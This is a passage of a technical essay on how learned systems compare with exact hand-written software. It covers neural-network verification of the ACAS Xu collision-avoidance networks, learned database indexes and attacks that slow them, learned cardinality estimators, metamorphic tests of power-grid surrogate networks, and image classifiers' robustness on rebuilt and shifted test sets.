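We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so simple bounds show only that y is at most 2. The verifier therefore considers two cases:

- If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0.5. The second neuron must then output 0, and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
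- If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0.5, and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

This proves the property for infinitely many values of x. Splitting on one neuron also settled the other. Reluplex delays such splits as long as it can, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on a single network and others on dozens, for 171 checks in all. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on five. For instance, it proved that none of the 42 networks tested gives "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead.

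Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated a property that Katz and colleagues then decided the networks did not need to have. The property was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks broke it because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real error. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network should give either weak left or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither and disagreed with the table.

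Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on their tables. The property that had exposed the real error held on the tables, which suggests that the error came from the networks' imitation of them. But four other properties failed on some of the tables. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had checked it on only one network, but it fails on the two tables for which the previous advisory was already a right turn. A failed check can therefore mean that the property is wrong, as when the requirement to slow down for a red light did not include a distance limit.

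### How far proof has scaled

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of these checks originally took days. The tool that came second, Vibecheck, is largely the work of AI. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

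The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it allow only a single pixel to change. The same network was also the largest a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One image-classification benchmark uses vision transformers, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

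Ladner and colleagues also report results for image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. A leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 5% of them overall and 14% for the hardest network. That network labelled 85% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% of the pictures that the label was correct and would stay correct after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, about the size of the change that caused the sloth to be labelled a race car.

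Such a proof covers tiny changes to one picture. The ACAS Xu proofs cover more meaningful regions because a few ranges of distance, angle and speed can describe "an intruder directly ahead", whereas no one knows how to describe every possible picture of a pedestrian this way.

Most verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function some networks use in their neurons. In exact arithmetic the function never decreases as x rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof about the exact function may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft.

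Tools that verify ordinary programs do account for rounding, but they perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

### Keeping the table's answers exactly

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without changing any advisory. They used *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes/no questions with identical parts merged. Suppose the answer is yes when "x and y" or "y and z" is true. A full tree that tests x, y and z in turn needs seven question boxes. A diagram that tests y first needs only three. If y is false, the answer is no. Otherwise the diagram tests x, and then z only if x is false.

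For ACAS Xu, the questions are about the 30 binary digits that identify a table entry. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical and can merge. The diagram's size also depends heavily on the order of the questions. For one table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 question boxes to 483,638.

| Version | Size per table | Same advisory as the table? |
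|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Yes |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | Not always |
| Networks with table fragments | At least 65 MB | Yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes |

Boniol and colleagues checked the resulting program against every table entry. On small aircraft-type computers, it took 3 to 7 millionths of a second on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, below the 120 that Julian and colleagues considered acceptable.

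The size comparison favours the diagrams because they store only the final advisory, while the tables and networks also provide a score for each option. ACAS Xu needs these scores when there are several intruders, because it combines the scores for each intruder before choosing an advisory. It also averages scores over several possible positions of an intruder to deal with sensor noise. The diagrams are therefore an exact replacement for the table only when there is one intruder in a known position. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge the problem with several intruders and expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

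Other researchers keep the networks and add a fallback, which they call a safety net, made of fragments of the original table for the regions where the network is unreliable. The engineers can find these regions in advance by comparing the network with the table, so Koopman's warning about overconfident networks does not apply here. But the fragments take up far more space than the networks. They would need at least 65 megabytes for each of the five tables, or at least 325 megabytes in total, which removes much of the reason for using networks.

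### Wrong answers within the training range

Few learned systems have a complete table to imitate, but a computer can try every input if the inputs are short enough. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports such exhaustive tests on small transformers whose restricted design allows them to be converted into readable Python code after training.

One task was to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists had up to seven values drawn from six symbols. One learned program got every list in its test sample right, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it output 6 at every position. Its code counted to seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had required it. If each symbol is equally likely, only one in 46,656 lists of length seven repeats a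 single value throughout.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second program of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000. All 42 were among the 222 lists in which some value occurred six or seven times, so the program failed on about a fifth of those lists. The missing label explains only some of these errors, since "six" was available as an answer.

The researchers added more lists with high counts to the training data and trained five new models. All five gave the right answer for all 335,922 lists, which is as good as a proof for these inputs.

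Retraining worked less well on other tasks. One was to list the values in an input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the original program gave 4, 4, 1 and the one with improved training data gave 4, 1, 1. Even after the changes, the program got only 58% of answers entirely right. On sorting, which programmers solved exactly decades ago, only one of five trained models passed the full check.

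Checking also becomes harder as the inputs get longer. On a related counting task, which one line of ordinary Python does correctly at any length, a verifier took about 100 minutes for lists of length seven. It had not finished length eight after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues tested every list of that length instead. Each additional value multiplies the number of possible lists by six, so there are about 3.7 quadrillion lists of length 20.

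## Database indexes and power-grid solvers: learned substitutes for exact code

A learned program can make many mistakes without doing harm if something corrects them before anyone uses the result. The counting programs that Lee and colleagues tested had no such safeguard, so wrong counts went straight to the output, but a learned database index has one.

An index lets a database engine find a record without reading the whole table. Most engines use a B-tree, a hand-written structure that works like a series of signposts, each pointing to a smaller part of a sorted list. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, replaced the signposts with a model that predicts a record's position from its key, the value that determines the order of the list:

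position ≈ F(key) × N

Here N is the number of keys, and F(key) is the model's estimate of the share of keys no larger than the given key. If the keys are consecutive integers from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, a straight line gives every position exactly. Real keys are less regular, so the predicted position is usually off by some number of places.

### A prediction with a known worst error

After training, the engine runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error in each direction. Suppose the errors range from −12 to +20 and the model predicts position 5,000 for some key. The key must then lie between positions 4,988 and 5,020, which leaves 33 places to search. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, needs at most six steps.

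The result is correct for every stored key because the model always gives the same prediction for the same key, and the engine has already checked the prediction for every key. This is enumerated testing with a complete list, so the guarantee is exact even if the model is inaccurate. If a bad model widened the window to 33,000 places, the search would take 16 steps instead of six. Even searching an entire list of 200 million keys takes only 28 steps.

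The guarantee doesn't cover keys that are absent from the list. A query for all orders since noon needs the first key at or after noon, even if no order arrived at noon exactly, and that key may lie outside the window. The engine can detect this by checking that the key it found is noon or later and the key before it is earlier than noon. Kraska and colleagues widen the window if the search ends at its edge. When building the index, they also replace any model whose worst error exceeds a threshold, such as 128 places, with a B-tree for that part of the list.

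Their index used very small models in two stages. The first stage chose which second-stage model would make the prediction. On 200 million timestamps from a university's web server, one version took 144 billionths of a second per lookup and used 1.5 megabytes of memory, while a tuned B-tree took 260 billionths of a second and used 13 megabytes. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) explains that a B-tree can also be approximate, since one that stores only every nth key can be up to n − 1 places off. Engines already had to search the last few places, so the learned index changes only how they find the approximate position.

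### New keys and harmful keys

The recorded errors apply only to the list the engine measured them on. If a key at position 5,015 has a prediction of 5,000 and ten new keys are inserted before it, the key moves to 5,025. That is five places beyond the window, so an engine that searched only the window would report the key as missing. The simplest remedy that Kraska and colleagues suggest is to collect new keys in a separate buffer, occasionally merge them into the list, and retrain if necessary. ALEX, a later learned index, leaves gaps in the list for new keys. It does not rely on recorded errors, but searches outward from the predicted position in steps of growing size until it has passed the key.

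Someone who can add keys may also choose ones that are hard to predict. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, tried this on a learned index that the search engine Manticore uses. The PGM-index fits a chain of straight lines to the data and starts a new line whenever the error would exceed a fixed limit. Harmful keys therefore make it larger rather than less accurate. The attacker in this experiment knew every key in advance and could add 10% more before the engine built the index. The PGM-index suffered most on one dataset of 200 million keys:

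| Index | Size before and after (MB) | Lookup time before and after (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|
| PGM-index | 0.01 → 1.2 | 0.65 → 0.79 |
| Two-stage index of the kind Kraska and colleagues proposed | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.54 → 0.72 |
| B+-tree, a common form of B-tree | 14.2 → 15.6 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

The PGM-index grew 120-fold but was still only a thirteenth the size of the B+-tree. The attack removed almost all of its speed advantage, whereas adding the same number of random keys slowed its lookups by at most 3%. Ordinary data that are hard to fit can matter more than an attack. On another dataset, the two-stage index took about 1.5 microseconds per lookup even without harmful keys, while the B+-tree took 0.9.

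Bad predictions can make ALEX run out of memory as well as slow it down. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, exhausted a computer's memory with a few hundred insertions. ALEX splits a part of the list in two when operations there become too slow. If an attacker inserts the same key over and over, all the copies land in the same half, so ALEX splits that half too, and so on. The table of pointers to these parts grows exponentially until the memory is full. The attack works only if the database accepts duplicate keys, and it exploits a hand-written rule for handling the model's errors rather than the model itself. A second attack forced ALEX to retrain constantly, which cut the operations it completed per second by a factor of up to 1,641.

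Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, measured much milder effects on ALEX. Harmful keys present from the start slowed lookups by at most 3%, while those inserted during use made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. Jue timed only the lookups between batches of insertions, which probably explains much of the difference, since retraining slows the insertions instead. Random keys from an attacker who knew nothing about the index's internal state did about as much damage as carefully placed ones. Jue adds that ordinary growth or a data migration could produce similar patterns of keys.

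### Estimates that nothing corrects in time

Before running a query, a database engine estimates how many rows each step will produce and chooses a plan based on those estimates. If the estimate is ten matching customers, the engine can look up their orders one by one. If there are actually a million, reading the whole table of orders once would have been faster. The user gets the right rows either way, but the engine usually can't detect a bad estimate until it has acted on it, and the plan it chose can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

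Researchers measure these estimates by their *q-error*, the larger of the estimated and true numbers divided by the smaller. If the true number is 10, estimates of 100 and 1 both have a q-error of 10.

Hand-written estimators keep statistics on each column and often assume that the columns are independent. Suppose 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2% are Civics. Under that assumption, the estimated share of Honda Civics is 10% × 2% = 0.2%. But every Civic is a Honda, so the true share is 2% and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10, which is a q-error of 10. A learned estimator can learn such correlations from the data.

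Wang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, compared five learned estimators with nine older methods on four tables, using 10,000 queries for each table. The largest table had 11.6 million rows and gave these q-errors, among others:

| Estimator | Median | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL (hand-written) | 1.19 | 3,255 | about 100,000 |
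| Count in a random 1.5% of the rows (hand-written) | 1.01 | 19 | 231 |
| LW-XGB (learned decision trees) | 1.00 | 6.2 | about 30,000 |
| DeepDB (learned, built on histograms) | 1.02 | 5.9 | 5,086 |
| Naru (neural network) | 1.01 | 1.35 | 16 |

Across the four tables, the best learned estimator beat the best older one in 15 of 16 comparisons. Advocates of learning would predict this for a task that resists explicit rules, and the advantage was greatest on rare, difficult queries. But the learned estimators LW-XGB and DeepDB had much larger worst-case errors than a method that simply counts matches in a random sample.

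The learned models' advantage also depended on the data staying the same. Wang and colleagues added 20% new rows in which the columns were much more strongly related than before. An engine uses the old model until the new one is ready, so if retraining takes 75 minutes and the data change every 100 minutes, the old model handles three quarters of the queries. Hand-written estimators refresh their statistics in seconds. When the largest table changed every 50 minutes, a commercial engine's 99th-percentile error was about 100 times smaller than that of DeepDB, whose quick update did not capture the new relationships. The added rows were deliberately extreme, so ordinary growth would probably do less harm.

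*Bespoke-Card* (Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that production databases still mostly use hand-written estimators. One reason is that the available learned ones handle only numeric conditions, while real queries often search text or test for missing values. Wehrstein and colleagues had AI agents write a Python estimator for one database and a set of typical queries, while a fixed program scored each draft against the true counts. On a benchmark whose queries combine many tables, the estimator's median q-error was 11.5, compared with 190.5 for PostgreSQL, and the queries took 33% less time in total. Writing it took less than an hour and cost under $10. The estimator counts as hand-written software, like the ACAS Xu tables. The agents tuned it to the benchmark's own queries, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

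Another approach is to keep the learned estimator and monitor it. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, first tried tracking the true counts for a sample of past queries and retraining when the errors grew. In one test this added 116 seconds of work and saved 66 seconds of query time. Their improved system tracks only queries where a wrong estimate would noticeably affect the plan, and it corrects the estimates immediately instead of waiting for retraining. With one learned estimator, it beat retraining at regular intervals on 14 of 16 query types and reduced the total time by up to 56%. Correcting only the single-table estimates sometimes made plans worse, possibly because errors had been cancelling out.

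### Tests that need no right answer

Wang and colleagues also found logically inconsistent estimates. When they narrowed a condition's range from 320–800 to 340–740, the true count fell but LW-XGB's estimate rose by 60.8%. Without knowing either true count, a tester can tell that at least one estimate is wrong.

*Metamorphic testing*, which SQLite's developers use in a simple form, is based on this idea. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both versions, and checks for that effect. Wang and colleagues proposed five such rules for estimators. For example, the estimates for the two parts of a range must add up to the estimate for the whole, and the same query must always get the same estimate.

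Naru, the most accurate estimator, broke three of the five rules. It uses random sampling, and its estimates for a single query with 1,036 matching rows ranged from 0 to 5,992 over 2,000 runs. DeepDB satisfied all five rules but still made very large errors after the data changed.

### Power grids with the labels changed

Grid operators have to set each generator's output so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. Conventional solvers calculate these settings from the physics, and several groups have trained neural networks to predict them. Comparing every prediction with a full solution would take a lot of computation. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) tested such networks with metamorphic relations instead.

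Suppose a network sets generator A to 60 megawatts and generator B to 40. The tester renumbers the generators in the input file, runs the network again and translates the answer back to the old numbers. If the settings are now 55 and 45, something is wrong, because the physical grid is still the same. Wherever the best setting for A lies, either 60 or 55 is at least 2.5 megawatts away from it. In general, if two answers differ by δ, and equally good solutions differ by at most D, one of the answers has an error of at least

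(δ − D) / 2

Here there is only one best solution, so D is 0. Nair and colleagues ignored differences small enough to come from rounding. They also solved both versions of each problem with a conventional solver and used only pairs whose costs agreed to within one part in a billion, after allowing for any cost the change itself added.

They tested 13 relations on five grids with between 14 and 4,661 connection points. The table shows five of the relations and whether two published networks, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M, satisfied them on every grid:

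| Change to the input | Correct effect | GridSFM | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the connection points | Same settings under new numbers | No | Yes |
| Reorder the rows in the table of lines | None | No | Yes |
| Add a separate, unconnected grid | None on the original grid | No | Yes |
| Swap the two ends of a line | None | No | No |
| Add a component with zero power | None | No | No |

In total, 504 of 831 checks failed. Each check tested one model on one grid for one relation, and a single bad example was enough to fail it. The total includes untrained copies and repeated checks, so it is not a failure rate for trained networks. In the main round, the two published networks failed 106 of 130 checks.

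Renumbering the 14-point grid changed one of GridSFM's predictions of reactive power, which supports the voltage, by 30 megavolt-amperes, or about 30,000 times the threshold. GridSFM's makers intend it for larger grids, but it also failed the renumbering test on grids of the intended size.

Nair and colleagues repeated the tests on copies of the networks with random parameters to find out whether training had caused the failures. LUMINA's untrained copies failed in exactly the same pattern as the trained network, and GridSFM's differed on only one relation. An untrained network's predictions are useless, but a suitable design would still make them consistent when someone renumbers the grid. Most of the failures therefore did not require training, and the training these networks received had not removed them. Other training might still make the inconsistencies smaller.

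Several of the causes lay in ordinary code that prepares the network's input. GridSFM's code gives each line in a loop of the grid a plus or minus sign, which depended on how the connection points were numbered. In the 14-point example, renumbering the points reversed 13 of 25 signs. Nair and colleagues patched this rule without changing the network's parameters, and the difference almost disappeared. LUMINA passes information along a line only in the direction the file lists its ends, so swapping the ends changes the result.

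Engineers could therefore trace part of the problem to particular rules, as they did with the flight plan program. But a version of GridSFM with all these repairs still failed 10 of the 13 relations. Training fits a network's parameters to the input it receives, so correcting that input later can make its predictions worse. Nair and colleagues could not show that any repair kept errors and violations of the grid's limits within 10% of their original level on every grid.

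Hand-written programs can fail such tests too. One simple rule for choosing as many unconnected points in a graph as possible breaks ties by point number, so renumbering the points changed how many it chose in 85% of cases. A solver can also fail and still give good answers. POMO, a learned route planner, produced round trips through 100 cities that were on average only 0.35% longer than the shortest possible, but rotating or reflecting the map changed the length of its route in 89.5% of tests. Running POMO on all eight orientations and keeping the shortest route removes this inconsistency, but requires eight runs instead of one.

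### The cost of catching a mistake

Substituting predicted grid settings into the physical equations is a more direct check. It shows whether power balances at each connection point and takes far less work than solving the equations. Nair and colleagues tested predictions from GridSFM and LUMINA, and none balanced to within 10 megawatts and 10 megavolt-amperes of reactive power at every point.

If an operator used such a prediction directly, the error would pass into the schedule. Some systems instead give the prediction to a conventional solver as a starting point. The solver must satisfy the equations before it finishes, so a bad prediction should mainly add time, as it does in an index. But a database can correct a prediction in a few steps because its list is already sorted, while these systems must run the solver whose work the network was meant to save. The balance check is also incomplete,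 since settings that satisfy every equation may still cost more than necessary.

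## Image classifiers tested on new photographs

Image recognition has no equivalent of the physical laws that a power grid operator can use to check a predicted setting, and no hand-written program does the task well enough to serve as a fallback. This section therefore covers how well classifiers work on images outside their training examples, rather than how they compare with hand-written software.

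Before 2012, the best vision systems were partly hand-written. Engineers wrote code that turned a picture into a list of features, such as how often edges ran in each direction within small patches, and only the last step, from features to label, was learned from examples. Researchers compared such systems on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best entry with hand-written features missed the right label in its five best guesses for 26.2% of the pictures. AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, missed it for 15.3%, and within a few years almost every entrant used neural networks.

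### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test of 10,000 photographs to see if the scores would hold (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

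| System | Original test | New test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152, a widely used network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Judged by its five best guesses, the best network fell back to roughly where the field had stood five years earlier. The hand-designed features lost about as many points as the networks, but that was 31% of their correct answers, against 13% for the best network. (This was the team's own version of the method, and it was well below the accuracy published in 2012.)

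Chance can't explain the 11-point drop, since a sample of 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about one point. Years of tuning to the old test are also an unlikely cause. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest networks should have gained little on the new pictures, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. Test error is guaranteed to carry over to use only if the mix of inputs stays the same, and even this careful attempt to recreate the mix differed enough to lower accuracy.

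### Accuracy on the line

The new scores were much lower, but they were easy to predict. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. It gives 71.8% for the best network, which scored 72.2%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such lines for many other pairs of test sets. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training examples usually moved it along the line rather than off it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even older methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fell on the same line as deep networks.

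A straight line in percentages can't hold everywhere, since this one predicts a negative accuracy for any system that scores below 18% on the original test. Miller and colleagues therefore stretched both ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On that scale, a line accounts for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A line drawn through just AlexNet and the best network in the table predicts about 25% for the hand-designed features. They scored 24.1%, so they were about as robust as their low accuracy would suggest.

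A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the line predicts. A small version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, correctly labelled 63.4% of the images in the original ImageNet test, so the line predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2% on the new test. It scored 56.0%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points.

This measure distinguishes networks that improve everywhere at the usual rate, which move up the line, from those that improve mainly on unfamiliar pictures, which rise above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that most methods designed to make networks robust did not raise them above the line on natural photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data.

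### New viewpoints, damaged pictures and new places

Other tests used photographs that differed more from the training pictures. For ObjectNet (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had people photograph household objects at odd angles, such as a chair lying on its side, and against unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). The networks of 2019 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

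ImageNet-C tests classifiers on damaged copies of the original ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. Each kind has five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. ResNets were far more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs, but their accuracy fell about as much when the photographs were damaged.

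WILDS, a collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, uses shifts that arise in actual applications. Miller and colleagues tested three of its datasets:

| Task | What is new in the test | How much of the variation a line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Classify sites in satellite images | Later years (2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013) | 98% |
| Name the animal in a wildlife photograph | Cameras in other places | 88% for networks first trained on ImageNet, 54% for the rest |
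| Find tumours in tissue samples | Another hospital | Little, with no consistent line |

The new cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, and the new hospital stains and scans its tissue differently. A hospital that buys such a system is in the same position as the new hospital, unless the developers trained the system on its slides.

### What made CLIP different

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web to match each picture with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared their best version with an ordinary ImageNet network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On other test sets, CLIP exceeded the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score by more than any earlier model had. It scored 72.3%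 on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6% for the other network, and 60.2% on sketches of the ImageNet categories, compared with 25.2%.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and it took further experiments to find out which ones made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the robustness mainly to which pictures the model was trained on, rather than to the number of pictures, the use of language or the training objective. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports an experiment with a fixed number of training pictures, in which models became more robust when the pictures within each category varied more.

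However, mixing training pictures from different sources does not reliably make a model more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) reports that a model trained on an even mix of two large web collections was less robust than one trained on the better collection alone, and doubling the number of pictures did not help. Which collection is better also depends on how the test pictures differ from the training pictures. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that no single source gives the most robust model for every visual factor, such as shape or pattern.

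### Pictures the models had already seen

CLIP may score highly because the web contains many sketches, and its training data may have included pictures like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

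The team then retrained CLIP after removing every picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training picture did, about 8 million out of 201 million. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For an ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on the original test, the line predicts about 14%. The removed pictures therefore explain only about 5 of the 36 percentage points by which CLIP had exceeded the line. But the remaining pictures included many sketches, so the experiment doesn't show that CLIP could recognise a sketch if it had never seen one.

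Exact and near-exact copies make even less difference to the overall score. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found 4.6% of ImageNet's test pictures in LAION. A CLIP model trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the leaked pictures and 53.5% on the others, so the leaked pictures raised its overall score by only 0.6 points. Leakage can also lower a score. ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of 789 test pictures, nearly all under a different label. A standard network gave the test label for only 30% of these pictures, probably because it had memorised the training label.

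Small specialist collections can have much more overlap between training and test images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that 28.8% of the test images in one public set of brain scans have a near-duplicate in the training set. In another set, 22.3% of the test images are byte-for-byte copies of a training image.

### Backgrounds as shortcuts

A network can also do well on its training pictures by learning a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on something other than the object itself. To test for one, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the land birds onto land (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2020). A network could then label 95% of the training pictures correctly from the background alone.

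Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The trained network scored 97.3% on average, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training, but only 60% on its worst combination. The lowest accuracy among the groups of test pictures is called *worst-group accuracy*. It rose to about 85% when the team changed the training to put extra weight on whichever group was doing worst and to keep the parameters small.

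The satellite task in WILDS uses the same measure, with regions of the world as groups. Koh and colleagues' standard network labelled about 53% of the later images correctly, but only about 32% of those from Africa, the worst region.

Worst-group accuracy is imprecise when groups are small. With only 100 test pictures in a group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of nearly 14 points. The lowest of many such estimates will usually be below that group's true accuracy, even if all the groups are equally easy. The tester also has to name the groups in advance, so somebody who sorted the birds by species without recording the background could have missed the problem.

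### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose every waterbird in the training set had been on water and every land bird on land. A network that recognised birds and one that recognised backgrounds would then score the same on any test from the same source. This is called *underspecification*. Several rules do equally well on the training data and the test, and details such as the random numbers that training starts from determine which one the network learns.

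D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of a network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on some of ImageNet-C's damaged pictures, especially pixelated ones.

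Accuracy on the line breaks down for the tissue samples in WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new one, so ordinary test scores could not be used to pick the best of them. Since the only answers are "tumour" and "no tumour", 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the random starting numbers were not the only cause. Altering the training pictures more heavily reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

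Hand-written software can be underspecified too. The three speed programs from the beginning give nearly the same results on dry and wet roads but very different results on ice. Someone reading their code can see which of them uses physics, whereas nobody can yet tell from the parameters of a large network whether it has learned to recognize birds or the backgrounds behind them.

One partial remedy is to write some of the rules into the network's design. Tissue has no right way up, so turning a slide does not change whether it shows a tumour. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a network built so that rotating a picture by a quarter turn rotates the network's internal features in the same way. On tissue from hospitals outside the training set, it beat the ordinary version by 2.3 points overall and was ahead on nine of ten hospital slides. This modest gain came from building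 in a fact about tissue that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Current models have largely caught up on the 2019 tests. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for CLIP-type models, none of which were trained specifically for ImageNet. The small and medium models below were trained on the same web pictures. The large one comes from Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025).

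| Test | Small (0.1 billion parameters) | Medium (0.3 billion) | Large (1.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | 67.5% | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test | 59.3% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 50.6% | 74.9% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled earlier networks | 27.8% | 72.4% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 73.7% | 90.5% | 96.5% |

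The last three tests use fewer categories than ImageNet, which makes them easier, so scores should be compared within rows, not columns. From the small model to the medium one, accuracy rose by 12 points on the original test, 24 on ObjectNet and 45 on ImageNet-A. The large model loses 5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, half as many as the best network of 2019. Its accuracy there is 5.6 points above Recht and colleagues' line, about as far above it as the small CLIP model of 2021. On this mild shift, later models' scores have mostly risen along a line parallel to the old one.

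When scores are this high, errors in the test itself affect the results. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some pictures contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. With the corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, whereas EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. The breakdown of EVA-02's results implies that it had matched at least 1,300 of the wrong labels. It had learned labelling mistakes from its training set, and the old test counted them as correct. The rebuilt test and ObjectNet also contain label errors, so the last few points on any of these tests are a poor measure of vision.

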